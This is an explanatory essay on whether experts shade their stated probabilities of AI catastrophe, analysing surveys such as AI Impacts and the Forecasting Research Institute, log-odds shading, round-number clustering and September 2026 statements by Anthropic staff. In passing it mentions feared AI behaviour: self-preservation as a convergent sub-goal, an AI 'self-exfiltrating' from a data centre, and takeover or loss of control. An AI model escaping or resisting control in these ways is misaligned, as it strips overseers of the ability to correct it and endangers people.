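# Strategic misreporting by experts and the information value of aggregated AI risk estimates

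## What is a shaded risk estimate?

In surveys and forecasting panels, AI researchers and other experts estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction, and the organisers combine the answers into one number. That number may not reflect what experts think, although newspapers, officials and other researchers quote it as if it does. An expert can believe one probability and state another because she wants to influence policy, worries how the number will make her look, or expects her colleagues to dislike her true estimate. Economists study this behaviour under the headings of cheap talk (communication that nobody can verify and that has no direct consequences for the speaker), reputation and strategic forecasting.

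An expert who believes the probability is 20% but tells a survey 8% has given a shaded estimate. Suppose the survey publishes the median of a few thousand answers, including hers. If only she shaded her answer, readers can still learn almost everything the median could have shown about the experts' beliefs, because one false answer moves it by at most one place in the ranking. If most respondents did as she did, the median is too low, but a reader who knew by how much could correct it. If they all answered 8% regardless of what they believed, readers learn nothing from the median about their beliefs.

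### Signal, belief, report

An expert's *signal* is her private evidence about the risk, such as experiments she has run or unreleased models she has watched misbehave. Her *belief* is the probability she holds after weighing all the evidence, including other people's views. Her *report* is the probability she states to a survey, a panel, a journalist or an official. *Shading* means deliberately reporting a probability above or below one's belief. An *aggregate* is one number computed from many reports, usually their mean or median.

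An expert's belief should take account of other people's views, and forgetting this makes honest experts look evasive. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a companion page to a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the risk above 50%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives his estimate as 10–20%. The higher number is his own impression, and the lower one is his estimate after taking account of the opinions of everybody he knows. On the definitions above, the lower number is his belief, so stating it need not be shading, though an expert could also defer to others in public without changing their private view.

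*Log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), are a better scale than percentage points for measuring how far an expert has shaded. Taking twelve points off 20% leaves 8%, but nobody can take twelve points off 5%. A belief of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and ln 0.25 is about −1.39. Subtracting 1 gives −2.39, which converts back to p = 1/(1 + e^2.39), or about 8.4%, so the expert in the example has shaded by roughly −1. The same shift takes 90% to 77%, 50% to 27% and 2% to 0.75%, because subtracting 1 always divides the odds by e, about 2.72. Shading by a constant on this scale is a modelling assumption, and real experts may not shade this way. The assumption is convenient because it never produces an impossible probability and never changes the order of the experts from least to most worried.

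### What does not count as shading

Some reports are inaccurate because of honest error, not strategy. Katja Grace, who leads the largest regular survey of AI researchers, discusses an example in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, respondents saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their answer in the form "1-in-X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than under the usual question. Grace doubts that the effect is general, since she knows of only one observation of it. But if a change of format can move an answer by a factor approaching a million, a surprising number is weak evidence that the respondent is being strategic.

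Rounding is a more ordinary cause of misreporting. A respondent who believes the risk is 0.0001% but assumes the answer should be a whole number will enter 0% or 1%. AI Impacts accepts that this probably happens often with very low estimates, but points out that it cannot explain a median answer of 5%.

An expert's estimate also depends on what they count as a catastrophe. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% probability that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. If asked for his "p(doom)", the field's slang for a personal probability of AI catastrophe, he could honestly give either number. An expert might choose the definition that yields the more convenient number. This resembles shading, and a survey can prevent much of it by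 specifying the event in the question.

Experts with different evidence and different reading can also give very different estimates without shading them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites public estimates ranging from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). His survey of 111 AI experts suggests one reason for the spread other than shading. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those less familiar with it were more likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation is modest (−0.23), so unfamiliarity leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

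Declining to answer is different again, because it removes a true number from the aggregate without adding a false one. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in the early 2010s on when machines would match human intelligence, later posted online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire", and the estimate he withheld was surely a sceptical one. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents for answers and got three, too few to show which way refusals skew the aggregate. People can also refuse for strategic reasons. When AI Impacts asked people why they had declined its 2024 survey, two of the twelve who replied mentioned wanting to prevent consequences that they expected from such research.

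### Why an expert might shade

The most obvious motive is to influence a decision. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He was supporting a colleague who had resigned with a similar warning, and within days politicians of both parties were calling for action, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Nothing suggests that Hubinger shaded his estimate. But any expert who followed that week learned that a stated probability can influence legislators, and one who wants regulation has a reason to overstate hers. A guide to weather forecast verification from the Australian research centre CAWCR says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when missing it would be costly.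 An expert who fears a hasty ban more than she fears AI has the same reason to understate the risk. Some experts who want caution may also have a reason to understate it. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that high numbers could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if listeners take them to mean that nobody can prevent the disaster.

A second motive is reputation, the wish to seem competent and well informed. Nobody can check the expert's estimate against the outcome for years, if ever, so her audience judges her by how the number sounds now. People who regard extinction as science fiction will find 8% a little less unserious than 20%, which gives her a reason to lower her estimate. She has a reason to raise it if her audience takes the danger for granted, because a low number can then sound ignorant. Fear of blame can also shift her estimate either way, since she may dread having called a catastrophe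 negligible or having raised a false alarm. A newcomer may even prefer a number far above or below the usual figures, to suggest that she knows something others do not.

An expert can lose friends, invitations or a job over her estimate even if everyone still respects her competence. The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which hundreds of researchers signed, notes that voicing concern about the most severe risks can be difficult. Employers are one reason. Hinton left Google in 2023 and, as Fortune (2023) recounted, could then talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. These pressures push stated estimates down, but in other settings social pressure pushes them up. Field describes a debate turning tribal, with "accelerationist" as a term of abuse alongside "doomer", and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked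 at OpenAI, has said that people who put the probability of doom below about 20% are "being very unreasonable". A junior colleague of his who believes 5% might well hesitate to say so.

### Accurate or informative

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, and they have useful terms for describing the effects of shading. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished consistency (the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment) from quality (the match between the forecast and the weather) and value (the benefit to the people who use it). A shaded forecast lacks consistency, but it can still be accurate and useful. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, imagine a forecaster who overstates the high temperature by 10°F every day, and another who announces the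 annual average high every day. The second is unbiased, because the errors cancel over the year, but the first may well be more accurate. The first is also far more useful, because anyone who notices the habit can subtract ten degrees, while no correction to the annual average would reveal tomorrow's temperature.

A risk aggregate is *informative* if it should change a reader's probability once the reader allows for how the number came about. Accuracy is harder to define for an event that happens once or never, but it can mean closeness to the probability that the experts' combined evidence would support. Suppose every member of a panel shades by −1. When the median belief is 10%, the published median is 3.9%, and when the median belief is 20%, it is 8.4%. Both published figures are well below what the experts believe, but a reader who sees 8.4% rather than 3.9% can still tell that the experts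 are more worried. Now suppose the members of another panel have all learned that 10% is the sensible answer and give it whatever they believe. If the evidence happens to support 10%, their median is exactly right, but a reader learns nothing about their beliefs from it because they would have said 10% anyway. Economists call giving the same report for different beliefs *pooling*. A later section works out mathematically when shading turns into pooling.

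Statisticians make a similar distinction. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) splits the accuracy gains of language models trained to forecast into reduced bias, added information about the outcome, and reduced random noise. Although overall gains were similar, one training method gained more than the others from reduced bias, and another gained more from added information. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) suggests removing the bias from forecasts before combining them, but removing it is the difficult step with AI risk estimates.

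A *naive reader* takes reports as beliefs, so she sees 8.4% and concludes that the experts believe 8.4%. A *sophisticated reader* allows for the incentives behind the reports. If she knows that the panel shades by −1, she adds 1 back and recovers 20%. But if she applies the same correction to a panel that answered honestly, its 20% becomes 40%. She also has to get the direction right, and knowing that an expert has a motive isn't enough to determine it. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications gaffe or fear marketing by a company about to sell its shares to the public. If it was a gaffe, he said what he believed, and his number needs no correction. If it was marketing, he inflated the number, and a reader should lower it. Someone who reasons that employees of AI companies normally have cause to play down the danger would raise it instead.

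### Who uses the numbers, and why nobody can check them

Officials often learn of expert opinion through journalists, who condense it further. Sandle (2026), for example, used the headline *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* for a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Other researchers use aggregates for comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the mean answer of an audience at Harvard, 50.5%, with the 16.2% mean and 5% median from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, but cautions that self-selection and changes to the wording and answer format probably account for part of the gap. Economists put individual experts' numbers into models. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), built scenarios to match published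 estimates and asked how much a social planner would pay to reduce the probability to zero. Funders of safety research face a similar question with real budgets. If the amount worth paying rises in proportion to the risk, an estimate of 8% justifies two-fifths as much spending as an estimate of 20%.

For most forecasts, experience would eventually expose the difference between a shaded estimate and an honest one. *How generalizable is good judgment?*, a study of forecasting skill, notes that experts predict better where feedback is regular and clear, and gives meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as examples of well-calibrated experts. Brooks and Doswell, for instance, could detect from 590 forecasts for Oklahoma City that the local office's temperatures ran about half a degree Fahrenheit too warm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that AI catastrophe has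 no historical record to draw on and no standard method for arriving at a number. Readers therefore can't check an expert's estimate against past outcomes or rework the calculation.

Even the outcome will provide little evidence about which estimate was better. If the period passes without a catastrophe, someone who said 8% will have given that outcome a probability of 0.92, and someone who said 20% will have given it 0.80, so the evidence would favour the lower estimate by only 1.15 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by 2.5 to 1, but if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to compare the estimates. The remaining standard is consistency, the match between what experts say and what they think. Brooks and Doswell describe it as the only kind of goodness wholly under the forecaster's control, and as difficult for anyone else to verify.

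## What do AI risk surveys report, and how are they answered?

In early January 2024 newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which described a survey AI Impacts had run the previous October. AI Impacts had written to every author it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the exact wording. For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. AI Impacts randomly distributed three versions of a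 later question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The version about the probability that AI advances would cause such an outcome got a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median was also 5% in the version with a limit of 100 years, but 10% in the version about humans failing to control advanced AI. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, and in June 2026 its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon".

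People who work on AI risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so strictly speaking these figures cover every cause.

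The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to elicit and combine predictions, also recruits "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. According to Grace and colleagues' summary, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with medians of 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally.

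The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Someone who thinks both scenarios are possible could honestly give an overall figure for 2100 anywhere between 2% and 10%.

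A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers without asking them for probabilities. In June and July 2024 it invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 3% named existential risk when asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. The team thinks that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are.

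### What respondents stood to gain or lose

A respondent's reasons to misreport her estimate depend partly on who will see her answer, whether the survey rewards accuracy, and whether she can guess that the result will be used in a policy debate.

| Survey | Who sees the answers | Payment and scoring | Signs of policy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Organisers; the public gets anonymised data | $50 for taking part, whatever the answers | Invitation spoke only of "the future of AI progress", but linked to earlier surveys |
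| Persuasion Tournament, June–October 2022 | Organisers; other participants read the arguments | Incentives for accuracy and for persuasive rationales | Openly about existential risk |
| UCL, June–July 2024 | Researchers; the public gets quotations without names | None | Questions on regulation and government funding |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Organisers; the public gets answers, without names, from those who consented | None mentioned | Questions on where the field should put its resources |
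| Expert AI Panel, May–June 2026 | The public gets medians; summary silent on anonymity | Not stated in the summary | Questions on governments restricting AI releases |

Anonymity removes much of the reputational reason to shade an answer, because nobody can think less of a respondent for a number they cannot trace to her. She may still want to influence policy, and anonymity if anything makes shading for that purpose safer, since nobody can confront her with her answer. AI Impacts left risk out of its invitation to avoid attracting people with strong views, but a respondent who had reached the extinction question could easily guess that her answer might reach a wide audience. AI Impacts notes that its first survey, from 2016, was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. The $50 paid respondents for their time and did not depend on their answers.

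The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, designed to encourage accurate forecasts and rationales that would improve other people's forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. These questions covered topics such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well on them overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their record so far therefore gives little reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, and it cannot show whether anyone misreported their estimate of extinction risk.

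The summit's organisers asked attendees for consent to publish their answers, so an attendee who feared that her number would look bad could keep it out of the published results instead of changing it. This may make the remaining answers more honest, but it can skew the median, just as refusals to take part can.

### Why honest surveys disagree

The surveys' median estimates for extinction or disempowerment range from 0.38% to 25%. Surveys can differ this much even if every respondent is honest, so the range alone does not show that anyone misreported their beliefs.

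Survey estimates differ partly because the surveys ask different people. Someone who thinks AI is almost certainly safe is unlikely to make a career of AI safety, so the median estimate at a meeting of safety leaders will be high even if no one exaggerates. Field found the same divide in his survey. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, while people in industry averaged 3.57.

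Even surveys of nearly the same community can disagree. *Existential risk from AI survey results* describes a 2021 poll that a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. The 44 who replied gave a median 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. A survey of 75 people from overlapping organisations, at about the same time, had a median of 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI. The second survey's question also covered deliberate misuse, so one would expect its median to be higher.

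The organisers of the two surveys publicly discussed their results and found several differences between the surveys. Of the respondents who gave an affiliation, 5 of 27 in the first survey worked at MIRI, against 1 of 43 in the second, and the MIRI staff gave a mean of 80%. But leaving out MIRI staff and everyone without a stated affiliation only lowers the first survey's median to 26%. Respondents to the second survey also had to choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and just two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. Respondents to the first survey may have known that its organiser thought the risk was high and wanted to please him, which would be shading. Because the surveys differed in all these ways at once, one cannot tell from the gap between 10% and 30% whether anyone shaded their answers.

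AI Impacts assigned questions to respondents at random, so its results show the effect of wording more clearly. The median probability was 10% for extinction through loss of control of AI and 5% for extinction from AI advances in general. The first figure should not be higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Chance may explain part of this, but the 2022 survey, with 738 respondents, showed the same reversal. On average, respondents also gave "extremely bad" outcomes 9% when they had to divide 100% among five possibilities, but gave extinction or disempowerment 16.2% when they considered it alone. If anything, the 9% should be the higher figure, since "extremely bad" is a broader category and respondents had to assume that very capable machines would exist. The difference probably comes from the format, because dividing 100% means leaving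 room for the other four outcomes.

Agreement scales have similar problems. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a journalist could write opposite headlines from the two figures.

Answers also depend on the time horizon and how the event is defined, sometimes more than on anything else. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, compares the two groups' estimates for 2100 from all causes. Experts put human extinction at 6% and superforecasters at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, experts gave 20% and superforecasters 9%, so the ratio between the groups fell from six to about two.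 Some attendees of the 2026 summit had trouble with the term "disempowerment". One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. People who define the term differently can give very different answers even when they expect much the same thing to happen.

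The most extreme case comes from a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which chose 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Karger says they each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and hardly converged. But when the organisers asked about the next 1,000 years, and widened the event to include the death of half of humanity together with a large drop in wellbeing, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Much of the disagreement was about timing, though the original figures made the sceptics seem to dismiss the danger.

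The UCL survey and the AI Impacts survey also conflict less than their publicity suggests. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by UCL team member Karanam, is subtitled "Our survey suggests not". But a researcher who puts extinction at 5% may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts found the same order of priorities when it asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for false information, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh. The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers, because it had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%). Adding all of these would raise the share to at most 12%, which is still a minority.

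### Who declines to answer

Even when its questions are well worded, a survey's median can mislead if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything, and said almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted it because it never specified how AI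 would cause extinction.

Many researchers share Dietterich's doubt about that assumption. In the UCL survey, 24% disagreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 25% took no side. But the assumption does not seem to explain the 5% figure, because the direct questions about extinction did not include it and their medians were at least as high.

AI Impacts has replied to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part in its survey. The invitation did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many can have been committed safety researchers. The most persuasive evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about those impacts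 only a little or very little. They are unlikely to have joined because of strong feelings about extinction.

This reply works better for worried people who are over-eager to take part than for people like Dietterich, who have thought about the subject and reject the questions. AI Impacts recorded 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. If all 492 had stayed and answered below 5%, that share would have fallen to about 49%, and the median to just under 5%. This is a worst case, and AI Impacts points out that visitors could see only three pages before having to answer something, and only the third mentioned extinction.

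Most non-participants never opened the survey, and their absence could also change the result. If researchers who would say 5% or more were 1.4 times as likely to respond as those who would say less, then fewer than half of all researchers hold that view. Differences of this size do occur. When Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. None of this would bring the median close to zero, but "at least 5%" is a less secure claim about the whole field than a sample of 2,778 suggests.

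However, a bias in who answers does not necessarily bias the result. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she gets too many such emails, and guessed that the survey would attract junior people. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations did respond less often, at 69% of the average rate, but senior and junior respondents gave similar probabilities of extremely bad outcomes.

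Response rates are a poor guide here, partly because organisers count them differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey, which includes everyone who started it. AI Impacts, defending its own 15%, puts the UCL rate at 4%, which matches the number of responses analysed. About 5% of the people contacted finished the UCL survey, and about 14% finished the AI Impacts survey. Even the AI Impacts results therefore leave out about six in seven of the researchers it contacted.

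### Clustering at round numbers

In the published figures, answers bunch strongly at round numbers. The median answer to AI Impacts' general extinction question was 5%, so at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less, and 47% answered 10% or more. At most about 3% therefore answered between 5% and 10%, although 6%, 7%, 8% and 9% are all reasonable estimates.

Because of this bunching, a small difference in responses can change the median a lot. In the version about losing control of AI, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, compared with 47%. That difference doubled the median from 5% to 10% because answers were bunched at those two values. The median can also stay the same while opinion changes. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% in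 both years, as it had been in 2016.

The many answers of 5% could be the result of honest rounding. Few people can tell a belief of 4% from one of 6%, so anyone between about 3% and 7% may write 5%. The data would show the same spike if people chose 5% because it sounds concerned but sensible, but then a reader couldn't infer even roughly what those respondents believe.

Rounding can also hide shading. An expert who believes 10% and shades her estimate down by 1 in log-odds gets 3.9%, which she might well round to 5%. An honest colleague who believes 4% would also write 5%. A reader who knows about the shading and adds 1 back to the log-odds of 5% gets 12.5%, which is too high for the first expert and far too high for the second.

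Some evidence favours rounding, or at least suggests that pooling isn't the whole explanation. Round answers are also common on questions where respondents have little reason to shade their answers. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half the funding, researcher effort or other inputs. They got many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question. Answers about extinction also varied with the time limit in the question. Without a limit, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, compared with 41% when the limit was 100 years, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. The limit should have made no difference if everyone were reciting a number that sounded sensible.

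A smaller group could still be pooling at 5% while the others answer honestly. To detect them, a survey could ask two random groups the same question and tell only one group that their names would be published. If the spike at 5% were larger in the named group, rounding could not explain the difference, because people have no reason to round more coarsely in public. AI Impacts promised all its respondents anonymity, so its data does not allow this comparison.

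## Do AI experts shade their public estimates?

Most of the evidence on whether AI researchers give different numbers in public and in private consists of people's accounts of what they or their colleagues say, and much of it is not about probabilities. A researcher who believes the risk is 20% shades her estimate if she tells a journalist 8%. If she talks to him only about AI-assisted bioweapons, and he never asks about extinction, she has left out the extinction risk. If she calls the risk "serious" because "terrifying" would sound hysterical, she has softened her wording. If she campaigns for safety tests although she would prefer a worldwide halt, she has moderated her public policy position. Her audience may think she is less worried than she is in all four cases, but only shading puts a false number into an aggregate.

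### The accusation of lying

In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of lying in public. They wanted a halt to all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across the board. They wrote that too many people had told them a halt would be best but infeasible, and that these people planned to argue for something feasible instead. These people expected to lose credibility if they voiced beliefs that sounded extreme, so they would be "tactical" in what they said while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Gabe answered that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention.

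Leahy and Gabe quoted nobody by name, but some people who replied recognised the behaviour they described, so it probably exists. By their account, people were mainly hiding their views about policy. Leahy and Gabe mentioned probabilities only briefly, writing that many people privately saw a more than 10% chance that "we all die" unless AGI progress stopped, but had not said so publicly.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the people accused of hiding a belief in a halt probably did not hold that belief. He put his own probability of doom at roughly 35% overall, 25% if the US government ordered a pause in scaling up AI models in 2024, 5% with a good regulatory agency that demanded safety arguments from developers, and 3% with a strong international pause of ten years or more that also covered hardware. Someone with these estimates could sincerely campaign for the regulator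 over the American pause. Leahy and Gabe might suspect that person of secretly believing in a halt, so a moderate proposal is poor evidence of a hidden belief. Greenblatt also gave his 35% estimate in a public discussion, which suggests he was not trying to look respectable.

Leahy and Gabe had singled out Paul Christiano for "the loudest silence". Christiano denied ever hiding his views about the dangers of AI, and his record supports him, since he had already published the estimates of 20% and 46% described earlier. Another commenter pointed out that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had also publicly given a probability of doom. The same commenter would gladly press a magic button that stopped AGI progress for 50 years, but thought a generic pause enacted by governments would be bad policy.

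A commenter who had talked to people in AI policy while evaluating a grant thought that many of them argue for regulation by talking about bioweapons. In the commenter's view, they do fear bioweapons, but they fear an AI takeover more and leave it out because it sounds too strange. The commenter did not consider this omission lying, but would consider it lying if they were asked point-blank about a takeover and implied a lower risk than they believed. The commenter guessed that many of them would do this, but admitted to having no specific evidence.

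For surveys, that guess matters more than the rest of the exchange, because a survey asks directly. An expert who never volunteers her fear of extinction does not distort a survey's median as long as she answers truthfully when asked.

The nearest thing to a test case in the discussion was Jason Matheny's testimony at a Senate hearing, when he was head of the policy research institute RAND. A senator asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Matheny began his answer with "I don't know" and went on to recommend standards, audits and controls on computing power. One commenter was convinced that Matheny was more worried than this suggested. Another thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Even if the first commenter was right, Matheny evaded the question without giving a false number, which would be equivalent to leaving a survey answer blank.

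### Talking about a milder danger

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, gave a similar account in 2025. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. He wrote that their boldest claim was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping everyone out in a process that could begin within three years. Soares also reported that some members of Congress privately praised the book he co-wrote on superintelligence but would not endorse it publicly.

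Soares was promoting the book and arguing that people should speak more bluntly, so he had reason to pick anecdotes in which bluntness works. The dinner guests left out the danger that he thought really worried them, but nobody in his story states a false probability. And if someone sounds more alarmed in private than in public, the private version could be the exaggerated one. Soares says some people dismissed his anecdotes because they thought the officials were probably just telling supporters what they wanted to hear. An official who dines with people worried about extinction has a reason to sound worried too.

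In an online discussion with Soares that year, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said he tries to say only true things in interviews, but is careful with the more sensitive parts and avoids some topics altogether. He conceded that viewers of a recent interview might draw wrong conclusions if they assumed he was speaking his mind fully. Jargon also helps, because "self-exfiltration" makes a less alarming headline than an AI escaping from a data centre. His account is first-hand evidence of omission and softer wording. The pressure differs between companies, though. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion called the world's approach to AI development incredibly reckless, and wrote that saying such things inside the company had not caused much trouble.

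### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, but did not call it fake.

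Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports Coxon's claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

Coxon compares the same people in two settings, so his post is better evidence than a general impression that insiders are worried. But he was describing how they phrase their concerns. He named nobody and gave no example of an executive who had told a reporter 5% and a colleague 20%. An executive can soften her phrasing without giving a number, for instance by talking about "serious risks that we have to manage". If Coxon is right, some senior people sound less worried in the press than they are, but his post doesn't show whether they would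 also misstate a probability.

Evan Hubinger answered that "Jacob is correct here" and gave the estimate of more than 10% within a decade that set off the political reaction described earlier. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Right after endorsing Coxon, he said "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", so he was vouching for his colleagues' fear, but not necessarily for the claim that they disguise it. His estimate could be true and still conceal the number he believes, because "more than 10%" is true for someone who believes 11% and for someone who believes 60%. Those beliefs are about 2.5 apart in log-odds, which is more than twice the shading of the expert who believed 20% and reported 8%.

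Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If the most worried employees speak guardedly to the press, news coverage will understate the fear inside the companies. But senior employees also tend to own more shares, so someone who suspects the companies of hype would also expect them to sound the most worried.

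Many senior people were speaking out by then. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that after Coxon's post, Christiano warned of a possible catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction did not seem an unreasonable estimate.

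Amodei also said, in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), that using an extra year or two to advance alignment could greatly reduce the risk that "something goes seriously wrong". That phrase could cover anything from a large fraud to the death of everyone, so an executive can use it truthfully whatever probability she gives to extinction. He went further the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. He presumably meant that companies had played them down, which would fit Coxon's account. This is a striking admission from the head of an AI company, but in that sentence he doesn't say who lied or give a number.

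Anthropic's official response was milder. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson told CNBC that Anthropic had always been open about both the unprecedented risks and the benefits it expected from AI. Koopman (2026), in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, likewise describes a company defending its safety record. The claim of openness is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic concealed the danger, but it doesn't settle Coxon's narrower point, because a company can warn of "unprecedented risks" in general while its executives sound calmer in interviews than they do in private.

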